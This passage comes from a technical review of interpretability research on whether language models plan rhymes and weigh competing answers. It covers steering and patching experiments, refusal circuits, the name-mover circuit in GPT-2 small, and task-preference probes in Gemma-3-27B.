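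They then patched activations between prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". If a position supplies the rhyme, patching it should make the model rhyme with the other word. Patching the line break in all layers at once changed the rhyme in this way in 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% in every other model. Patching the last word of the first line did so in 76% for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B. These two models therefore hold decodable rhyme information at the line break but barely use it there.

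Gemma-3-27B moves rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the last word changed the rhyme in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 transfer most of this information, since sending the other prompt's rhyme through these heads alone produced an effect of 57%.

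The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the peak could plausibly lie anywhere from 48% to 78%. The researchers repeated the test with steering vectors and many more prompts and found the same move at about the same layer.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen started with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. They gave descriptions of professions and objects to Qwen-3 models with 0.6B to 14B parameters, and recorded whether each model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

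Many of these models have active features for the noun, such as "accountant", before they produce the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where the model had chosen correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where it had failed. Neither edit had much effect on prompts that needed "a", probably because the models favour "a" anyway.

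The "accountant" features might promote "an" only because their output vectors resemble it. To check, the researchers froze all the other features so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. This made the effects much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, including some that promote "an".

On couplets, by contrast, the 14B model's attribution graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line, although the model rhymed about 60% of the time. Features that mark the approaching end of that line make the model attend back to the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward.

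Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning directly by editing the model's features at the end of the first line. They set the features for the original rhyme to −3 times their activation and those for another rhyme to 7 times theirs. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words leading up to it changed too. But with the steering still on, the model reached the new rhyme about as often from the original words as from the rewritten ones. The models therefore met the condition for forward planning but showed little backward planning.

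In a minority of couplets, features for one specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers used these features to steer the models in ordinary children's stories. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word in a coherent sentence adapted to it.

### Edits right before the rhyme

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) made the edits closest to those on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The main example is a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth line stops just before its last word, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin weakened features for words ending in "-out" and added a feature for "around", making this edit at each token of the prompt in turn.

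The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position but the last, where it jumped to 0.457. In Llama, a similar edit raised the probability of "that" to 0.777.

The first version of the paper called the effective position the "planning site". The corrected version of July 2026 calls it the "commitment site" and clarifies that it is the final token of the prompt and that editing the line break has no effect. An edit at the final token changes only the next word, so the spike doesn't meet the condition for forward planning.

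A prompt that stops right before the rhyme also leaves the model little to plan. Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), instead ended the prompt at the line break and let the model write the whole fourth line. The same kind of edit at the line break made the injected word the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples from Gemma 2 2B, but it didn't redirect the rhyme.

The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the patch. This test needs no transcoder, so it is much better evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep a usable rhyme at the line break.

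### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Edit | Where it changed the rhyme | What counted as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Add the difference between two rhyme families | Last word in all models; line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B | Any word in the new family |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Turn one rhyme's features down and another's up | End of the first line, mainly in the 8B and 14B models | Any word with the new rhyme |
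| Ma and Rui | Replace activations with those from another prompt | Last word in most models; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Any word with the new rhyme |
| Jacopin | Turn one rhyme's features down and add another word's | Final token of the prompt | One particular next word |

The studies don't really disagree about the line break. Jacopin's models are among the smaller ones, in which the other studies also found no strong effect at the line break. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the one apparent exception to their result. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, because Gemma 2 9B does and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't.

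The lack of effect at the last word, "about", in Jacopin's sweep is harder to explain, because the other edits succeed at this kind of position. The difference in method is probably the reason. Mean-difference steering and patching insert information that the model normally stores at that token, and they tend to work in the earlier layers. Jacopin's "around" feature enters at layer 22 of 26, when later tokens may already have received the rhyme information. It also promotes a particular word, whereas the model may need a description of a sound.

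Jacopin considers the inert line break compatible with improvisation, in which the model selects its rhyme only when it has to write it. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest how the model could do this without a stored plan, by attending to the first line once the second is nearly finished.

The two studies set different standards for backward planning. A model passes Maar and colleagues' test if its second line makes that line's own rhyme more likely than chance. The last few words can be enough, since "bathed in a golden" already suggests "light". Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does, and they kept steering the model during the test. Strong steering could hide a modest contribution from the words. The two results are consistent if models prepare for a rhyme over the last few words of a line but seldom over the whole line.

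### One edit, two candidates

None of these disagreements is about whether a model compares candidate rhymes. A model could keep a single rhyme at the last word, move it to the line break and prepare a whole line for it without ever representing a second one.

The edits also make comparison hard to detect, because they usually remove one rhyme and add another in the same step. The mean-difference vector subtracts the old rhyme family's average and adds the new one's. Patching overwrites the old rhyme with the new. Hanna and Ameisen turned one set of features down and another up. In each case, the new rhyme should become more likely whether the two rhymes inhibit each other or affect the output independently. None of the researchers weakened only the old rhyme, which would have tested for inhibition.

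Maar and colleagues report only the difference in logits between "every trick" and "sun and rain", so it is unclear whether the logit for "sun" rose, the logit for "every" fell, or both.

One pattern in Ma and Rui's results looks like winner-take-all. When they patched the outputs of one, two or three of the top attention heads at the line break, almost no completions changed rhyme, but when they patched five, 46% did. The old rhyme might seem to suppress the new one until the new one is strong enough.

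But heads that act independently can produce the same threshold. Suppose the old rhyme starts 8 logits ahead of the new one and each head narrows the gap by 1.6. After three heads the gap is 3.2, and the softmax gives the new rhyme a probability of about 4%. After five heads the gap is zero and the probability is 50%, even though each head contributed equally and there was no suppression. A threshold would indicate competition only if it appeared in the activations before the softmax.

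Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but it failed when they blocked both. Editing only the line break to introduce a new rhyme therefore leaves the old one available at the last word. Maar and colleagues suspect that this is why steering at the line break is slightly less effective. Later words can attend to either token, so the two rhymes could compete for a head's attention. If the weight on the last word fell as the rhyme at the line break grew stronger, that would suggest they were competing. The published experiments don't vary the strength of the second rhyme in this way.

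Jacopin's follow-up comes closest to adding a rival rhyme without altering the original one. In one condition, it injected "around" at the line break and suppressed nothing. The number of lines in Gemma 2 2B that ended in the poem's natural rhyme fell from 220 to 164 out of 720, but the direction of the effect differed among the four prompts. An injected word can also change a line's ending by changing how the line begins, without the model comparing the two rhymes.

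### A thirteenfold shift in attention

Jacopin's first paper has a more direct hint of competition. It compares injecting a new rhyme alone with injecting it while suppressing the natural rhyme, and measures how strongly the prompt's final token attends to the edited token.

The attention head that changed most was head 5 in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, which normally gives the edited token a weight of 0.316. Suppressing "-out" and injecting "around" lowered this weight by 0.046, about 13 times as much as the 0.0035 drop from injecting "around" alone. Summed over all 208 heads, the changes were 0.191 with both edits and 0.017 with injection alone, a ratio of about 11.

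Jacopin summarises this as "Suppress clears the channel; inject fills it." On this reading, the natural rhyme blocks the new one by occupying a route to the output, as a competing plan would.

Alternatively, the natural rhyme's features may affect attention on their own, so that removing them has a large effect whether or not another rhyme is present. If suppression alone lowered the weight by 0.0425, adding the injection's 0.0035 would give 0.046 with no interaction. If the rhymes compete, the combined change should exceed the sum of the separate ones. Jacopin reports no measurement with suppression alone, so the ratio of 13 is consistent with both explanations.

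The order of the layers favours the simpler explanation. One of the suppressed "-out" features acts at layer 16, but the injected "around" feature enters at layer 22, so a head in layer 21 can respond only to the suppression. Injecting "around" alone shouldn't have changed this head at all, so the 0.0035 change is hard to explain unless that run used a different feature or setting. In the combined run, the whole change in this head must come from the suppression, so it isn't evidence about whether "around" gained access to anything.

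The shift also occurred without a change in the model's choice. Jacopin measured it with the edit at the position of the third line's rhyme word, "about" in the example. The position sweep had shown that an edit there leaves "around" as improbable as before. With the edit at the final token, where it does redirect the output, the same head's attention to the edited token *rose* by 0.023. Jacopin also acknowledges that the ratio comes from a single prompt in a single model.

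Suppressing the features may not even remove an "opposing vote". Jacopin later found that they are inactive at the final token, and pushing an inactive feature below zero adds a second vector to the model rather than removing anything. That vector points away from "-out" and may happen to favour the new word. The check covered only line breaks, some mid-line words and the final token, so it doesn't settle whether the features were active at "about".

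The contribution of suppression also varies widely. Jacopin repeated the final-word edits without suppression on three combinations of Qwen3 model and rhyme. Injection alone kept 96% of the effect in one, a third in another and 7% in the last. There, injection alone multiplied the target word's probability by 1.21, while both edits together multiplied it by 16.4.

If the two edits act independently, suppression must account for the remaining factor of 13.6. The softmax can account for some of it, because removing a share $p$ of the total probability from the suppressed words multiplies the probability of every other word by $1/(1-p)$. This effect alone would produce a factor of 13.6 only if the suppressed words had held about 93% of the probability. A direct increase in the target word's logit could make up any shortfall. The target's probability stayed below two in a million, so the case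 provides little evidence about how the model chooses between plausible rhymes.

Injecting the new word also doesn't always require suppressing the natural rhyme. In Jacopin's first sweep of Llama 3.2 1B, 36 of the 47 pairs used injection alone, because the transcoder had no suitable features to suppress. These pairs showed the same spike at the end of the prompt as the other 11. Together, the results fit an added push toward the new word or the removal of an opposing influence at least as well as they fit competition between the two words, and the thirteenfold figure shouldn't count as a test of inhibition.

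### "Light" against "night"

Most of these experiments steer towards a whole rhyme family or a single target word. An appendix by Maar and colleagues has the only test that steers between two named words, "light" and "night". Because the words rhyme, steering between them keeps the rhyme sound the same and changes only which word the model is more likely to produce. This test is therefore the closest open-weight counterpart to the "rabbit" and "habit" pair.

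The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and kept the few that led to the right ending at least 80% of the time. They used these lines to compute a steering vector at the line break, applied it to a new first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", and sampled 500 continuations. Steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, less than it changed the probability of whole rhyme families. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

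These data cover a runner-up, but only how often it ended the line. The researchers didn't measure either word's activation inside the network, and the vector again strengthens one word as it weakens the other. They could avoid strengthening "light" directly by using a vector that only weakens "night", which they could get by comparing lines that suggest "night" with lines that have the same rhyme but suggest neither word. Any rise in the activation of "light" in later layers would then be evidence of inhibition, provided that unrelated words didn't rise too. Repeating the original steering on prompts where "night" starts with a larger or smaller lead would show whether the strength needed to flip the choice depends on that lead.

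Hanna and Ameisen's article task also has natural rivals. Someone who handles financial records could be "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper", and the choice of noun decides the article. In an appendix, the researchers forced the models to continue after the wrong article. They scored only whether the expected noun appeared, and even the best models produced it only 30% to 40% of the time. A noun like "bookkeeper" could have been active before the article, or the model could have come up with it only after reading "a".

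## Inhibition between possible answers in language models

The clearest case of one response inhibiting another in a language model is Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice between answering a question and declining to answer it. This choice is simpler than choosing a rhyme, and none of the rhyming experiments shows one candidate inhibiting another.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

When the model continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it guesses "Pickleball". When a user asks in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a sports figure of that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activate this group directly, so it appears to be on by default. "Unknown name" features activate it further. Sports features still push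 the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features push it more strongly to apologise.

The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. On this prompt, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and the attribution graph shows that these inhibit the "can't answer" features.

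The researchers tested this by editing the "known answer" features. Strengthening these features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When the researchers weakened them on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declines. Strengthening the "known answer" features weakened the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features and made the model invent a reply, and larger increases had larger effects. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model names a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features are weakly active during this response. Suppressing them substantially strengthened the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and eventually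 the model declined.

In the Karpathy example, weakening one group of features raised another before the output. This is the effect the inhibition test is meant to detect, and the softmax can't produce it. Because the patching was constrained, some of the rise may only reflect what was already in the attribution graph. The switch from a wrong answer to a refusal is better evidence that the inhibition is real, and Lindsey and colleagues also treat changes in output as their most important check.

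### Inhibition in one direction

In the accumulator equations, each option lowers the other. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe has only half of this arrangement. If $b$ is the default push towards declining and $k$ is the activation of the "known answer" features, a simple version is

$$x_{\text{decline}} = \max(0,\; b - w k).$$

With $b = 2$ and $w = 1$, raising $k$ from 0 to 2 switches the refusal off. $k$ depends only on whether the model recognises the subject, so clamping $x_{\text{decline}}$ to zero would leave $k$ unchanged, whereas under mutual suppression $k$ would rise. Lindsey and colleagues describe no inhibition from the "can't answer" features to the "known answer" features.

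The "known answer" features would suppress the refusal in the same way for any other reply, so they aren't a candidate answer either, whereas "basketball" is. Strengthening them on the Batkin prompt produces an arbitrary sport because it removes the refusal, and the model then names whichever sport has the most support.

The Karpathy prompt also suggests that the inhibition depends on whether the model recognises a name, not on how good its answer is. The only paper the model could offer was wrong, so if it had compared the quality of the two responses, it should have favoured declining.

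Some of the results didn't fit the researchers' account. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer. In general, the edits had to be very large relative to the features' normal activations to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, ran into the same problem in Gemma 2 2B. They found a feature that was active for 88% of invented names and for no real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 didn't change how often the model refused. Evidently, a feature can reliably indicate that a name is unfamiliar without causing the model to refuse.

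### Answering and abstaining in open-weight models

Other models may not start from a refusal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the logit of the likeliest token that begins an answer, subtracted the logit of the likeliest token that begins an admission of ignorance, and wrote the difference as a sum over attention heads and MLPs:

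$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}} = \kappa + \sum_k v_k.$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ is the remainder. Support for answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. Support for abstaining came mostly after that and was often too weak to outweigh the support for answering. On average, the models favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

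This pattern could arise without inhibition, although it looks like late components overruling an answer that early ones favoured. Components that contribute independently would also produce a sum of contributions. A late component can lower $\Delta$ by supporting "I don't know" without weakening anything that supports an answer. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether components on one side suppress those on the other.

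Their ablations give another reason to doubt that the components divide into one group that promotes answering and another that promotes abstaining. Removing the components they label "commitment-promoting" caused many more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). Their method selects components that favour answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so a selected component could still push towards abstaining when a question has no answer. Removing it would then remove that push.

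### Choosing between Mary and John

In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the inhibited candidate is a name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Across 100,000 examples with different names and places, the model gave the name mentioned once a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

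A few late attention heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend to a name and copy it to the output. Four earlier "S-Inhibition" heads (S for the subject, John) attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and change where the name movers attend. When the researchers replaced the signal from these four heads with one recorded on sentences containing three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

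Because attention weights sum to one, lowering the attention score of one name raises the weight on the other. Suppose a name mover would give each name a weight of 0.4 and all other tokens together 0.2. If inhibition lowers the attention score of "John" by 2, its weight is multiplied by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ before the weights are rescaled. The weight on "John" ends at 0.08 and the weight on "Mary" at 0.61, although the attention score of "Mary" hasn't changed.

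So one candidate is inhibited before the output, but not by its rival. Other heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and pass on where it first occurred. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in these heads' output, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by at least 88% as much as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves. Changing which name was repeated, while keeping its position, had less than 8% of that effect. The signal mostly steers the name movers away from a position, whatever name is there.

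Adding a further mention of either name separates this repetition rule from a contest of strength:

| Sentence | Average lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits | "John" ranked above "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Mentioning John again slightly hurt "John", whereas it should have helped if a more prominent name suppressed a less prominent one. Mentioning Mary again hurt "Mary" a lot. Wang and colleagues don't fully understand the last row, but they note that the inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in that case.

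In a well-known example of apparent backup in the same circuit, knocking out all the name movers reduced the gap between the two logits by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ahmad and colleagues later applied graded changes to this circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the change, and all seven were already opposing the signal before anyone removed it. Their response to a knockout is therefore not the release of a rival name from inhibition.

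### Looking for the same heads elsewhere

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for this circuit in three open-weight models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected the five heads in each model that attended most to the repeated name at the end of the sentence, replaced their outputs with averages, and counted how often the right name was still the most likely next token. As a control, Xu did the same to random heads in the same layers.

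| Model | Accuracy before | Without inhibition-type heads | Without random heads (average) | Heads that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −33 points | −4.4 points | Heads that attend to the previous token (−82 points) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −32 points | −6.6 points | Inhibition-type heads |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +1 point | −10.6 points | Name movers (−18 points) |

In OLMoE, removing the inhibition-type heads didn't lower accuracy, but it cut the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95. These heads therefore widen the margin between the names but usually don't determine which one the model chooses, so an experiment that recorded only the model's choice would have missed their effect.

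In Pythia, removing only the name movers slightly improved accuracy. Removing the inhibition-type heads as well lowered accuracy to 37.6%, and the wrong name's logit was then 0.47 higher than the correct name's on average.

Xu's experiment supports a weaker claim than Xu's description of the OLMo heads as classical inhibition, because Xu chose the heads by where they attend and measured only the output. Heads that attend to "John" could lower the logit of "John", raise the logit of "Mary", or redirect other heads, as happens in GPT-2 small. Xu also did not test whether repetition triggers the OLMo heads.

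Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, since it gave the right name the higher logit in only 57% of cases and ranked it first among all tokens in 13%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. A stricter measure could explain an accuracy below the 99.3% of Wang and colleagues, but not Xu's 57%, which compares the same two logits as their figure. Differences in the prompts are a likelier cause, though none of the three studies establishes this. The conflict doesn't affect Xu's results for the larger models.

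### Wrong answers that come to mind first

Asked for the capital of Illinois, many people think of Chicago before Springfield. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for a similar delay in 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. After each layer $\ell$, they applied the model's final normalisation and output weights to the residual stream and computed

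$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{intuitive}).$$

They summarised the resulting curve with two measures:

- Change of mind: how far the model leaned towards the intuitive answer before moving back. If $m$ is the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer, the measure is $\min(0, \Delta_L) - m$ when $m$ is negative, and zero otherwise.
- Time to decision: the layer from which the model prefers the correct answer all the way to the end. If it never does, the measure is the number of layers.

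Suppose a five-layer model gives values of 0.2, −1.5, −0.5, 0.8 and 2.0. The change of mind is 1.5 and the time to decision is 4. If the last two values were −0.5 instead, the change of mind would be 1.0, because the value recovers only from −1.5 to −0.5. The time to decision would be 5.

Hu and colleagues compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. Besides capitals, the questions covered animal categories (a whale is a mammal but resembles a fish), professions with a stereotyped gender, and logical arguments whose validity conflicts with common beliefs. Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, but the change of mind didn't show this pattern for professions or logical arguments.

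The results varied with model size. On questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-2, the smallest model, ranked the wrong city above the right one throughout its layers. OLMo-2 13B did so in its middle layers and then switched, while Llama-3.1 405B ranked the right city higher throughout. Across all the tasks, medium-sized models tended to switch answers most and the largest settled on an answer earliest. Tempting answers also delayed larger models less.

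Adding the measures to the models' final probabilities also gave better predictions of how accurately and quickly people answered. So the same factors often make a question slow for both models and people.

The leading answer can change between layers without any competition inside the model. Suppose an early layer adds 2 to the logit of "Chicago" because Chicago is strongly associated with Illinois, and a later layer adds 3 to the logit of "Springfield" because it has retrieved the capital. The Springfield logit minus the Chicago logit goes from −2 to +1, which gives a change of mind of 2 and a late decision, even though neither answer has affected the other.

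Because $\Delta_\ell$ is a difference, it also can't show whether "Springfield" rose or "Chicago" fell. Medium-sized models switched answers more even on questions without a tempting answer, so the measure picks up something besides interference from such an answer. Hu and colleagues only read the models' states. To test whether "Chicago" inhibits "Springfield", one could remove "Chicago" in the middle layers and check whether the features for "Springfield" grow stronger or appear earlier.

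### The experiment still to run

In the Sokoban network, directions compete through winner-take-all inhibition, and cutting the connections between two directions kept both routes active. None of these language-model studies ran an equivalent test on two candidate answers. Such a test would need a prompt on which two candidates are active, such as "rabbit" and "habit" or the two diagnoses. A researcher would lower candidate A's activation in small steps within its natural range and measure candidate B's features in later layers, before the output.

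The true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues come closest in design, but they measure how much each component contributes to the verdict, not how active a rival's features are. Their scale for the size of an edit would carry over. If A's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on a matched prompt that doesn't suit it, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

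Suppose the "rabbit" features have an activation of 10 after the line about the carrot and 2 after a similar line that doesn't suggest a rabbit. Setting the features to zero is a dose of −1.5, which is outside the natural range of +1 to −1. The rhyming study's edits used −10 times the normal activation, which would be a dose of −26.5.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that the more closely what a neuron writes into the residual stream matches what a later component reads from it, the more strongly that component tended to respond. The rank correlation across 81 components was 0.73. The match can be computed from the weights alone, and the same calculation could narrow the search to the features of B that A is most likely to affect directly.

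If B's features rose steadily as the researcher lowered A, and features for unrelated words didn't, A would be inhibiting B. The researcher would then lower B and measure A, because a one-way connection like the one in the known-answer circuit would produce only the first effect.

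## Choosing between two tasks in Gemma-3-27B

When a user writes both candidates into the prompt, each has its own tokens, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of tasks. Their experiments on Gemma-3-27B come closer to passing both the score test and the flip test than those on rhymes, diagnoses or names.

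### A utility for every task

The prompt presents two tasks and tells the model to choose one, name it and complete it. Gilg and colleagues collected such choices over a pool of 6,000 tasks, which ranged from ordinary user requests and competition mathematics to harmful requests. They then gave each task a utility, a number that makes the observed choices as likely as possible. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula for the probability of choosing task A over task B:

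$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

Here $\mu$ is a task's utility and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84%, and a lead of 2 gives 98%.

Utilities summarise behaviour, and a model could choose consistently without representing them. To look for such a representation, the researchers showed the model each task alone and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

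Unlike a probe for the margin between two candidates, this one can't do the subtraction itself, because it only ever reads one task.

### Value or content

The probe could still get these results by recognising content. Gemma often chooses mathematics and avoids harmful requests, so a probe that detected only the topic would do fairly well.

For the score test, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the rest of the prompt. When they added a sentence such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's readings for tasks about cheese correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.88 when the prompt and the type of task had opposing effects, as when a model told to hate cheese was offered a maths problem about cheese. In another test, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. The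 task matching those interests had the highest reading of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons.

These prompts state the preference outright, so the shift might be predictable from the text alone, without any evaluation. As a baseline, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. They compared the two probes on 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic and followed by a reply that carried it out. They gave the model these conversations either with no persona or with a prompt to play a man who enjoys cruelty. The table shows the average probe reading at the end of the reply for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

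| Prompt | Preference vector in Gemma-3-27B | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil persona | +1.15 | −1.01 |

With the evil persona, Gemma's readings favoured the harmful requests, but the encoder's didn't. The difference in the encoder's readings still shrank by about two thirds, so the text alone accounts for part of the shift. A persona that claimed to have inner experiences also reduced the difference in Gemma without reversing it, so the reversal isn't a general effect of role-play.

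The reversal is less robust than the table suggests. It appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, before the model has chosen, the evil persona shrank the difference in both models but didn't reverse it. The persona's own choices provide better evidence about this earlier point. Its utilities correlate at −0.15 with the default model's, yet the probe trained on the default model predicts them with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation is weak, but it should have been negative if the probe had only learned the default model's preferences.

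Together with the biography test, this is good evidence that the reading depends on how the model evaluates a task. Gemma therefore comes close to passing the score test, although the readings come from prompts with a single task, not from while the model is choosing between two.

### Steering both tasks at once

In the main steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues gave the model prompts containing two tasks. At layer 23 of 62, they added the preference vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from the activations on the other task's tokens. They used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders, and set the steering strength $c$ as a fraction of the average size of the activations.

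At $c = -0.06$ the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time, and at $c = +0.06$ about 99%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The swing was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. It was nearly as large under six personas, where the average rate rose from 5% to 95%. Even the evil persona chose the harmless task when the steering favoured it, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona more closely.

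The researchers picked the layer using a separate set of 50 pairs, though the two sets shared some tasks, and they chose 0.06 as the endpoint after seeing the results. The exact figures therefore somewhat overstate the effect, but these choices can't explain a swing from 1% to 99%.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. *Models have linear representations* reports that steering with a probe from layer 31 shifted choices by only about 17%, even on pairs where the model was already undecided. The later study found that steering worked best in layers 17 to 26 and hardly at all above layer 35. The probe predicted utilities best at layer 32, so its accuracy at a layer was a poor guide to how well steering there would change choices.

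Steering the two tasks in opposite directions can't show which change produced the effect. If lowering a task's score always made the model reject it and raising a score did nothing, the curve would still run from 1% to 99%.

### Steering one task

Gilg and colleagues also ran a flip test, in which they steered one task's tokens and left the other's untouched. They steered each task in a pair in turn, so the model would choose the steered task half the time if steering had no effect.

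Steering only one of the two tasks produced a swing of about 50 percentage points, roughly half the swing from steering both. On pairs of harmless tasks, strong negative steering made the model reject the steered task almost every time, but positive steering left the rate of choosing it near 50%. When at least one task was harmful, positive and negative steering had effects of similar size.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that scores saturate because the model already values most harmless tasks highly. Suppose a score can't exceed 2 and both tasks in a pair score 1.9. Steering one task up by 1 raises its score only to 2.0, and under the formula for utilities the probability that the model chooses it rises from 50% to 54%. Steering it down by 1 lowers its score to 0.9, and the probability falls to 16%.

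Results under the evil persona support this explanation. That persona despises harmless tasks, so they should score low, which leaves room for steering to raise them. Under this persona, positive steering of one harmless task raised its rate above 70%.

A veto could produce much of the same pattern. A task with a very low reading would trigger something like a refusal, and the model would do the other task by default, however good or bad it was. This would be closer to a single plan with a fallback than to a comparison. A veto doesn't easily explain why raising one task's score works on pairs with a harmful task, unless the steering lifts a veto that was already there.

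The push needed to make the model reject a task should grow with that task's lead over its rival only if the model compares scores. The published curves group pairs by whether the tasks are harmful, but the researchers have a utility for every task and could regroup the same data by the gap between the two tasks' utilities.

Even a clear dependence on the gap wouldn't rule out independent votes. The model names its choice at the start of the reply, so the comparison could happen in the softmax, as with Leela's first move. Gilg and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on how much a task stands out in the prompt.

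An inhibition test would be simple here, and the order of the tasks would provide a control. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first task can affect the second task's reading but not the reverse. If steering the first task down raised the second task's reading, that would suggest inhibition. Any change in the first task's reading after steering the second would have to be a measurement error.

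### A direction the model can do without

If Gemma chose only by comparing scores along the preference vector, deleting that direction should leave every pair of tasks tied. Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the activations at every token, and the model's choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. This was also true at layer 23, where steering worked best.

Deleting a random direction instead left only 75% to 96% of choices unchanged, although random steering had no net effect. The results can differ because the deletion experiment counted every changed choice, while the steering experiment measured the overall shift, where changes in opposite directions cancel out.

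Together, the steering and deletion results show that strong steering with the vector can determine the model's choice, but that its ordinary choices don't depend on the vector. Other directions may carry the same information. After removing the preference vector from the activations, the researchers could train a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, and they could repeat this several times. The later probes failed on new topics, so they had probably learned facts about particular topics. However, the second probe tracked the utilities of different personas about as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

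Gilg and colleagues think the model may spread the computation over many directions. They also think one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations for deleting it to matter. Deleting a group of directions together would help distinguish between these explanations.

The size of the push matters for the same reason. The researchers give it as a fraction of the activations' overall size, which doesn't show how the push compares with the normal difference between a popular task and an unpopular one. A more natural flip test would measure a task's reading under the evil persona, then set the task's reading to that value in a prompt without the persona.

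### No effect in Qwen

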